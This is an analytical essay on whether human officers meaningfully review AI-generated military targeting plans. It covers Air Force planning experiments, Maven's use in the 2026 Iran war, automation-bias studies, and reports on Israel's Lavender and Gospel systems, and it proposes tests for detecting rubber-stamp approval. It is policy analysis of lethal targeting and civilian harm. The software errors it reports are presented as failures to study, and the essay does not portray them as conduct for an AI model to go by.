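The argument for including systems that wait for an officer's approval is that a government could easily avoid a treaty that left them out. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would cover only systems that attack unless the officer vetoes the strikes. But a hurried officer may end up with the same strikes under either kind of system, as with the earlier batch of forty. A government could therefore escape the treaty's limits by adding an "approve" button, without giving the officer any more time to think.

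Adding decision aids could also stall the treaty. The experts took three years to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, and governments then argued over whether they could "negotiate". All 128 members would have to accept a wider scope, including Russia, which wants each state to decide how humans control its weapons. States that already use targeting software in war would have a further reason to refuse.

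A broad clause might also cover software meant to protect civilians, such as a program that checks targets against a no-strike list or estimates how many people are in a building. Slow reviews could keep such tools out of use, which would be a real drawback. But these tools can also do harm. If a program wrongly reports that a building is empty, an officer may approve a strike they would otherwise have refused.

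Governments could close much of the gap without covering every planning tool. The Geneva definition already depends on whether an attack happens "without intervention" by a person, so the drafters could specify that nominal approval doesn't count as intervention. The treaty would then cover the batch of forty but not a tanker schedule or a no-strike list. Inspectors would find the rule hard to check, and Russia and Turkey would probably object, but it would require much less of other governments than a treaty on all military software.

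## Does machine speed push people out of the decision?

Orchestration software produces engagement plans quickly, but the officers who approve them read no faster than before. This makes a rule against nominal approval harder to follow. Officers lose control of the decision when commanders let more plans arrive than the officers have time to review, not through speed alone. Armed forces have strong reasons to let that happen.

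### When review becomes the slowest step

Staffs used to spend most of their time gathering data and drafting plans, so a commander could often review one plan while the staff prepared the next. Suppose the software at the port's headquarters now drafts sixty plans an hour, and a careful review takes six minutes, long enough to look at recent images, check the no-strike list and consider another weapon. Reviewing every plan this carefully would take six officers working full time.

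| Reviewers on duty | What happens to sixty plans an hour |
|---|---|
| 2 | Each plan gets two minutes, or each gets six and 40 plans an hour go unreviewed |
| 6 | Each plan gets six minutes, provided nobody ever pauses |
| 8 | Each plan gets six minutes, and the officers are busy 75% of the time |

Six officers are not enough, because plans come in bunches. If plans arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the backlog in front of six officers keeps growing. The standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly four minutes with seven officers and about one minute with eight. If an enemy division broke cover and all sixty plans appeared at once, eight officers would need 48 minutes to review them, and a missile launcher could be miles away by then.

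A commander who doesn't want to slow the software down can add reviewers, shorten the reviews, approve plans in batches, or let the system act unless someone stops it.

Adding reviewers protects judgment best but requires the most staff. Eight officers on each of three daily shifts makes 24 people, more than the entire 20-person Maven cell described earlier. Someone senior must also delegate engagement authority to them. Armies have delegated authority before. Simonetti and Tripodi describe how Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian general, coped with a vast battlefield by giving commanders general directives and leaving the details to them. They fear that modern networks encourage the opposite, because a leader in a distant capital can now see the same picture as a squad and may want to direct the squad personally. At six minutes per plan, a general who personally approved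 every one could review only ten an hour.

Shortening the reviews is easy and hard to see from outside, because the same officer still presses the same button. But with two minutes per plan, the officer will probably stop asking whether a different weapon would spare the farm. Approving plans in batches does less damage if the plans really are alike, such as ten strikes on launchers in an empty desert. If one of the ten launchers is beside a school, an officer who approves all the strikes at once is likely to miss it.

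Under the last arrangement, the rate of attack no longer depends on the number of reviewers. Two officers who spend six minutes on each plan will review 20 of the 60, and the other 40 attacks will go ahead without review.

### Why armed forces want the speed

Military writers often describe a decision as a loop with four phases: observe, orient, decide and act. The idea comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. It implies that a force which completes the loop faster can act before its enemy has understood the situation. Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while deciding still needs a person's judgment and experience. Deciding would then take up a larger share of the loop's total time. They also discuss "hyperwar", an imagined future in which both sides respond almost instantly and human decisions nearly disappear from the loop.

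Competition for speed can push people out of the decision even if neither side wants that. If enemy guns can hit an artillery battery four minutes after spotting it, a battery that waits six minutes for approval may be hit before it fires. Its commanders will cut the review to three minutes, which gives the enemy the same reason to shorten its own. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that this need for speed could lead officers to delegate decisions to software even when they know it makes mistakes. The paper gives this as one reason to expect over-reliance, but does not present it as a finding.

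*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that US Army leaders hope Maven will help firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At six minutes each, those decisions would occupy 100 people for the full hour. In a cell of 20 doing nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Time pressure varies by target. A launcher may drive away and a gun may shoot back, but a fuel dump will still be there hours later. A force can therefore hurry where minutes matter and take its time elsewhere, if its procedures distinguish between urgent targets and those that can wait.

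Speed may also be less useful than its advocates assume. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, the American commander had told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Yet the fighting was still going on in late November.

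### Missiles and drones that arrive together

The case for automatic fire is much stronger when a force is defending itself against a salvo, many missiles or drones launched together. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the 2026 war, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

Suppose forty drones and missiles are three minutes from the port. Two officers who split the objects between them would have nine seconds for each, and a careful review lasting six minutes would end three minutes after the explosions. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because even forty officers with one object each would have only three minutes to study it, agree on who fires what and launch the interceptors.

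Time is only part of the argument. If officers hesitate over the launcher in the wood, they usually just miss an opportunity, but people at the port may die if they hesitate over an incoming missile. The interceptor is also aimed at a munition with nobody aboard. And a commander can define the permitted targets narrowly in advance, for example as objects descending toward the port above a certain speed, so people can exercise much of their judgment before the attack, when there is time for it. The Directive exempts supervised local defense from senior review for similar reasons.

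Automatic fire can still go badly wrong, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The software may also use up scarce interceptors on cheap drones and leave none for the missiles that follow. In case it cannot stop everything, a commander should decide beforehand whether it protects the fuel depot or the hospital first.

None of this justifies automatic attacks on the launcher. Speed matters there too, because destroying the launcher might well prevent the next salvo. But "a vehicle under trees" is a far vaguer description than "an object falling toward the port at several times the speed of sound", and people live near the wood. A force could reasonably let software fire the interceptors while an officer decides whether to attack the launcher.

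### What the Air Force experiments measured

The best public figures on planning speed come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In each two-week experiment in Las Vegas, software developers build planning tools and battle managers test them. ExecutiveGov reports that in the first, in April 2025, crews worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. That order somewhat favors the prototypes, because the crews had already had practice by the time they used them.

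The DASH 2 experiment, in the summer of 2025, covered choosing a weapon for a known target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this by hand and then built tools to help. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

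That works out at 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent six minutes on each would need 30 hours for a single problem, so other software would have to discard almost all the solutions before a person saw any.

Many of the solutions were also wrong. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though the organizers estimated that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said that the software might, for example, pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon even though clouds would block the weapon's view. He said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while the crews took 16 minutes to produce three, but the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He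 blamed this partly on the short preparation time and expected that people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future. A weapons specialist would notice the clouds at once, but an officer who has only two minutes and uses them to confirm that the target is a launcher might miss the problem.

#### DASH 3

The most quoted result comes from DASH 3, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British participants. Software from seven teams had to produce whole courses of action, including routes, timing and supporting aircraft. People took about 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48% of their plans viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard. These figures appear in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an account by an Air Force public affairs office.

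Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had an hour, and the organizers kept them under pressure.

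The participants also worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data they normally use. People and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the 97% result had converted every spreadsheet and written passage into a form its software could handle. A headquarters at war might not have time to repeat this whenever the situation changed. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

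The gap between 48% and 97% may be smaller in practice for two other reasons. The 97% is for the best tool, while the 48% is for people in general, and Henley gives no percentage for the other tools. DASH 3 also didn't fully simulate the weather. The organizers themselves announced effects such as a closed airfield, so the result doesn't show that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH 2. Ohlund did report that his team saw no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant outputs.

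Even so, the software was probably much better than the crews at this task, and a commander would be foolish to ignore it. But its mistakes may be harder for a reviewer to catch. Suppose a crew produces one plan every 19 minutes and 52% are flawed. The reviewer then sees about three plans an hour, of which one or two are flawed. Software that drafts sixty plans an hour, with 3% flawed, also produces between one and two flawed plans an hour, but the reviewer has to find them among about 58 good ones. DASH 3 did not measure how many a reviewer would find.

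#### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment called MASH, which joined three steps. One tool recommended what to do about an object, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for doing it, and a third built the full plan. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them. Joining steps can make errors more frequent. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final plan is right about 91% of the time.

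Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team used the tool to complete five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour, the time it had needed for one a week earlier. This is one team's experience after a week of practice, and Ohlund said the data analysis was still going on, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

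The U.S. Air Force held another DASH round in July 2026. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the run. Those changes are a useful test because software that keeps planning under the old rules could produce dozens of unauthorized attacks before anyone noticed. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures for this round.

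### Maven, from exercises to the war with Iran

Maven Smart System is an example of similar software in use outside the laboratory, but much of what people repeat about it is hard to check. Probasco's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the source of the comparison between about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps and more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

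The 20 people worked in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, while the 2,000 supported a cell that was fighting a war. Probasco does not explain how anyone measured either group's performance, and considers the system's operational details unsuitable for publication. The comparison is decent evidence that a small staff with Maven can move targets through the process quickly, but not that it can check them as well as a larger staff could. Kahn and colleagues cite the study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but the hundredfold difference Probasco reports is in staff numbers.

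The military has since come to depend on Maven. By April 2026, the Pentagon had decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget (CSET, 2026, *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). By September, it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

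#### The official record

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, has published running totals of the targets it struck in Iran. The table adds the average number struck per hour and the number of reviewers needed at any moment to spend six minutes on each target.

| Period from February 28, 2026 | Targets struck | Average per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
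| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 42 | 4.2 |
| First 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 26 | 2.6 |
| First 13 days | About 6,000 | 19 | 1.9 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 14 | 1.4 |

Pentagon officials gave the first-day figure at a briefing on March 2, according to The Washington Times (2026). The other totals come from CENTCOM fact sheets. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reported the 48-hour total from one of them, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) covers the first 13 days, and a CENTCOM sheet dated April 6 gives the last total.

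The April sheet lists aircraft, ships and types of target but does not mention AI. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said that AI tools had cut work that used to take hours or even days to seconds, and that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He didn't identify the tools. At a later Pentagon briefing he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. That could be true even if the human reviews were very short.

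#### What outside accounts add

Accounts of Maven's part in the war come mainly from journalists and analysts. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel on a fellowship, puts Maven at the center of the targeting effort. Brennan writes that Anthropic's Claude added a layer of reasoning within Maven and that Anduril's Lattice software combined sensor data. The Washington Post gave AI part of the credit for the 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026).

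Still, the first day is a poor example of machine speed, even if software helped staffs organize and update the target list. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it the culmination of "months and in some cases years" of planning, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*.

A better example is the more than 4,000 "dynamic" targets that emerged during the fighting, or roughly a hundred a day. Caine said that US forces "immediately addressed" them, according to LatestLY. The military hasn't published how long anyone had to review each one, or how many proposed targets reviewers rejected.

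Feldstein told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing intelligence was "exceedingly small", but gave no number. If he is right, the number of strikes doesn't fully explain the lack of time. Five officers on duty at any moment could have given every target struck on the busiest day an average of six minutes, and a force with 50,000 people in the region could have supplied those officers. The real burden was certainly heavier, because reviewers must also examine the targets they reject, attacks come in waves, and checking a building properly can take several specialists many hours. Even so, how commanders staffed the reviews seems to have mattered at least as much as the software's speed.

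Haste alone is also a poor explanation for the worst known mistake of the war. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Officials confirmed American involvement to reporters, and press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings. If the site was on the list that planners had prepared over months, they had plenty of time to find out that it was a school, but that time would help only if someone was responsible for checking.

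### Could faster planning leave more time to judge?

Supporters of these tools reply that speed can help human judgment. If software drafts the plan, the officer can spend the saved time thinking about it. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, said AI could free up time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare". Elizabeth Frost, who led the July 2026 round for the Air Force's research laboratory, said the round had shown that a well-designed tool can free up an operator's mental resources.

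Software that drafts plans faster gives the commander more time to judge each one, as long as the number of plans stays the same. Suppose the launcher will leave the wood in 25 minutes. If a crew needs 19 minutes to draft a plan, the commander has six minutes to judge it. If software drafts the plan in one minute, the commander has 24, enough to ask for new images of the farm and compare both weapons.

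Machine speed can give people more time to decide, as it does with warnings to pilots. Brennan cites a general's estimate that AI cut the time for threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The pilot still decides how to respond and, by that estimate, has about 20 to 30 more minutes to do so.

But in those 25 minutes the software could draft 25 plans instead of one. If a single officer must approve them all, the 24 minutes leave less than a minute for each, compared with the six minutes the slow crew allowed.

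Most of the evidence suggests that armed forces will use the time they save to produce more plans. Sochia's team used the tool to complete five or six taskings in the hour that one used to take, which still left about ten minutes for each. Ohlund described the benefit of MASH as a larger number of options for commanders. The Army sets its goal in decisions per hour, and Feldstein said that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. This doesn't prove that review gets worse, because people may review a plan better in ten minutes with good preparation than in a hurried hour. Sochia also said that the tool gave his team accurate data. But staff who are measured by output will tend to use any spare time to produce more.

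Militaries won't necessarily use the time they save to protect civilians either. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He said militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent them, so they don't get those features. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

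A commander who wants the 24 minutes therefore has to limit how many plans each officer handles. With two reviewers and six minutes per plan, the port's headquarters would stop at twenty plans an hour, although its software could draft sixty. That limit is difficult to defend during a missile attack, because one of the forty plans left out might have destroyed the launcher that fires next.

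## Do human reviewers catch the software's errors?

A limit of twenty plans an hour gives each of the port's two reviewers six minutes per plan, but the extra time helps only if they use it to find mistakes. In experiments, people given good automated advice have missed many of its errors. The number they missed depended heavily on the task and the people, and no armed force appears to have published a comparable figure from a real war.

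Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistakes. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. If the school beside the fuel dump is missing from the program's map, the officer may never look for one. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice despite better evidence, for instance by approving a strike on a "launcher" that is plainly a farm truck in the drone video.

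People can also trust software too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is known to be reliable. An officer who dismisses a correct warning that a building is occupied may kill the people inside. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion.

### Flying with an automatic monitor

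Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button at points on a map and watched a set of gauges.

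Half of the students also had a program that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the program could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the program failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
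| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the program followed its wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one. They did this even though they thought the program was less reliable than it was. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underrated its instructions by a similar amount.

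Students with the program still did better overall, because it helped them more on the 88 ordinary events than it hurt them on the other 12. If they had behaved the same way with a worse program, they would have lost this advantage once it failed on about a fifth of events. But this score counts every event equally, whereas in a real headquarters, handling eleven more plans correctly would not make up for bombing a school.

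Skitka suggested that people make these errors because they take the route that needs least thought, try less hard when they share a task, and tend to treat a computer as an authority. If sharing a task is part of the problem, adding a second reviewer may not help much. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission.

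Professionals make these mistakes too. In simulated flights, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today, although researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

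### Why reliable software makes people less watchful

Making the software more accurate reduces its errors, but it can also make people worse at catching those that remain. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the research in 2016 and found, according to Kahn and colleagues, that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

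At the port's headquarters, an officer who reviews ten plans an hour for eight hours sees 80 plans. If 5% are wrong, the officer has about four errors to find in each shift. At 1% there is less than one per shift, and at 0.1% there is one every twelve or thirteen shifts. An officer who checks carefully for two weeks and finds nothing may reasonably conclude that the time would be better spent on other work.

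The officer may also never learn about the errors they missed, because a mistaken approval looks the same as a correct one until evidence of the mistake arrives. Rejecting a plan leads to an argument the same day, but evidence that a bomb hit the wrong house may take weeks to reach the headquarters, if it arrives at all.

### Choosing a Tomahawk

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment closer to the work of orchestration software. The US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected up to 128 missiles in a single strike, so somebody would have to choose quickly which missile to send if a new target appeared.

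Cummings and Guerlain tested 64 engineering students on a paper mock-up of the operator's screen after about an hour and a half of training. The mock-up showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time remained to redirect each one. Every student did one trial with only this information and one in which symbols also ranked the three candidate missiles. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the algorithm could not take one piece of intelligence into account.

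Students decided much faster with the ranking, which accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision time that other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.374). Overall, they were no more accurate with it. They chose the wrong missile significantly more often when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). They took no longer over wrong rankings, so the conflict with the intelligence does not seem to have made them stop and think.

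The experiment was small, and Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test of accuracy does not establish cause and effect. The trials with a wrong ranking also gave students an extra fact to consider, which may have made those trials harder regardless of the ranking. But the set-up closely resembles the choice between weapons X and Y, in which software ranks the options and an officer may have information that the software lacks.

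Cummings and Guerlain dropped the rankings from their next prototype, and planned to reconsider leaving them out once they knew more about how people made the decision. The software would still find every missile that could reach the target, because searching through 128 missiles would overwhelm a person. The operator would then choose from the missiles it found, without a recommendation.

### Advice that comes after a first answer

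Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Directive's 2023 revision, and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and answer. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

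Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. People with the least background switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that their views become more balanced once they know a lot.

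The curve is plausible, but some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without time pressure, barely better than chance. Someone who is nearly guessing has little reason to insist on a first answer, but a trained analyst may have good reason to.

#### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide.

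| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Reported algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row better shows how often wrong advice misled people, because the second includes rounds in which the AI was right. The third row also adjusts for differences between the groups, including their practice scores and background in AI. On either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as the public.

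The last row is less useful. Kahn and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice. But only about half of the advice was correct, so a rate of 44% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly all the correct advice. The count probably includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and the AI agreed. If so, it is a poor measure of how much either group distrusted the software.

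The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. In the matched public sample, the description had almost no effect. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but less likely to think AI was more accurate than people.

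This result is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may be part of the reason, though they cannot prove it. The cadets took a twelve-minute survey with no lives at stake. They were volunteers, 45% of the 529 invited, who earned a little course credit. The public sample answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI familiar. The survey also could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a school that nobody had mentioned.

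Both groups committed to an answer before seeing the advice. With orchestration software, an officer usually sees the recommended pairing first and may never form an independent opinion. For that reason alone, I would not expect the cadets' 8.3% to hold in a targeting cell.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

Research with Israeli military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest for strikes likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when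 participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky criticizes legal scholars for assuming, without testing the idea, that officers will rubber-stamp software's recommendations. The criticism is fair, and this is the most realistic of the experiments. But approving fewer of the software's strikes doesn't show that participants caught its errors, because a soldier who is wary of every recommendation will stop some right strikes as well as some wrong ones. The difference might also mean that participants trusted human officers too much.

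Closing the gap is good only if the added details help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, explanations did lead to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

People may also ignore the software. In battlefield simulations that the Australian Army Research Centre describes, participants did not always consider the AI's data when deciding whether to use lethal force.

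These results are less contradictory than they look, because Skitka's students were busy with several tasks and had little to lose, while the Israeli participants faced a grave decision. Officers in a targeting cell make grave decisions under a heavy workload. They may well start out wary and relax after the software has been right a few hundred times, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

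### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known reports of hasty review concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Gospel helps identify fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender helps identify people, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute. Gospel could reportedly produce up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research group.

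In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the testimony of six intelligence officers about Lavender. According to Utrecht University, the officers said that at its peak it had marked 37,000 people as potential targets. Longreads (2024) quotes the article as saying that one officer described human staff as often only a "rubber stamp". That officer usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

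That check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the magazine also reported that Lavender misidentified about 10% of the people it marked and that the military considered this tolerable. If that rate applied to all 37,000, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. But nobody outside the military knows how it measured the rate or how many of those people it attacked.

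Even a list of that size did not require such short reviews. Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Six minutes each would take 3,700 hours, or about 46 eight-hour shifts for each of ten officers. Confirming a person's identity properly could take much longer than six minutes, but a large military at war can spare more than ten officers.

#### The denial and the later accounts

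The Israeli military rejected this description. It called Lavender a database and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. According to Space War, a spokesman added that both an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target. According to the AI Incident Database, the military had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

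A later *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted in the *NZ Herald*, cites an intelligence official who said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. *The Jerusalem Post* reports that an analyst also vets Gospel's recommendations before they enter the military's "target bank". Kahn and colleagues cite the *Washington Post* investigation and conclude that the first reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

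That conclusion seems too strong if it rests on the official procedure. A rule requiring an officer to sign off doesn't determine how long the officer takes, and two people can each approve a target in 20 seconds. But the accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish what happened in every unit. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared these accounts with the *Guardian*, so the *Guardian*'s coverage doesn't independently confirm them.

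Abraham's sources said the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. If so, the short reviews resulted from a command decision, and even officers with no automation bias might have reviewed the lists just as briefly. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules. He also warned against jumping to conclusions, since the military had given no independent access to its systems.

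The Israeli military has not published how long reviews typically lasted, how many recommendations officers rejected or how often Lavender was wrong. It is also unclear whether somebody else had done a longer check before the 20-second review, which would make the short review much less alarming.

### Fewer errors per plan, but more wrongful strikes

Lowering the software's error rate doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful strikes, because reviewers may then catch a smaller share of the errors and the force may carry out more plans. Suppose the port's headquarters improves its software, and every plan that passes review leads to a strike.

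| | Old software | Better software | Better software, more plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share wrong | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong plans | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of errors caught | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Errors that pass | 30 | 8 | 80 |

With the same number of plans, the better software cuts the number of wrong plans that pass review from 30 to 8, even though reviewers have become half as good at catching errors. But if the headquarters uses the new software to produce ten times as many plans, 80 wrong plans pass. The total exceeds the old 30 once the headquarters produces more than 3,750 plans. To keep it at 30 with 10,000 plans, reviewers would have to catch 70% of the errors, although each error is now harder to find.

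The commander may sincerely report that the system has become safer, because the share of plans that are wrong after review has fallen from 3% to 0.8%. However, because there are many more strikes, people living near the targets would face 80 wrongful ones instead of 30. The extra strikes might shorten the war, which would count in their favor, but the error rate is no evidence of that.

These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. The comparison also leaves out good plans that reviewers wrongly reject. On average, a reviewer who rejected 40% of the old software's plans at random would catch 20 of the 50 errors, the same number as the reviewers in the table, but would also reject 380 good plans.

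### How to recognize nominal approval

An investigator can look for signs that the officer lacked the time, information or freedom to judge, since the signature doesn't show whether the approval was careful or nominal.

Review time is the easiest thing to check, because software can record when an officer opened a plan and when they approved it. If the rules require a look at recent images and the no-strike list, an officer who approved a plan in 20 seconds probably skipped something. A short review does not prove this, since the officer may already have been watching the target for an hour. The evidence is stronger if nearly all approvals are equally quick, whether the target is a launcher in a desert or a house in a city.

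A low rejection rate is limited evidence that reviews are nominal. If 1% of plans are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects only ten in a thousand, and a careless one might reject none. A better measure is whether officers reject wrong plans more often than good ones, which an exercise could test by mixing known errors in with ordinary plans. If ten errors were planted, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors would have only about a 0.6% chance of missing them all, so missing all ten would be strong evidence that the reviews were nominal.

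An exercise could also test whether officers judge the options independently. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, points out that ranking, framing and narrowing information constrain a person's judgment even when that person formally decides. Organizers could swap the positions of weapons X and Y on the screen without changing anything else about them. If officers approve whichever weapon is at the top, the ranking is determining their choice. Organizers could also check the records to see whether officers opened the source images or looked at an alternative.

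The software holds less evidence of whether officers lack the freedom to refuse a plan. An investigator would have to find out what happened to officers who refused, such as whether a superior overruled them, whether the same plan came back unchanged, or whether refusing counted against them. If nobody in a unit has ever refused a plan, it would help to ask junior officers in private what they think would happen if they did.

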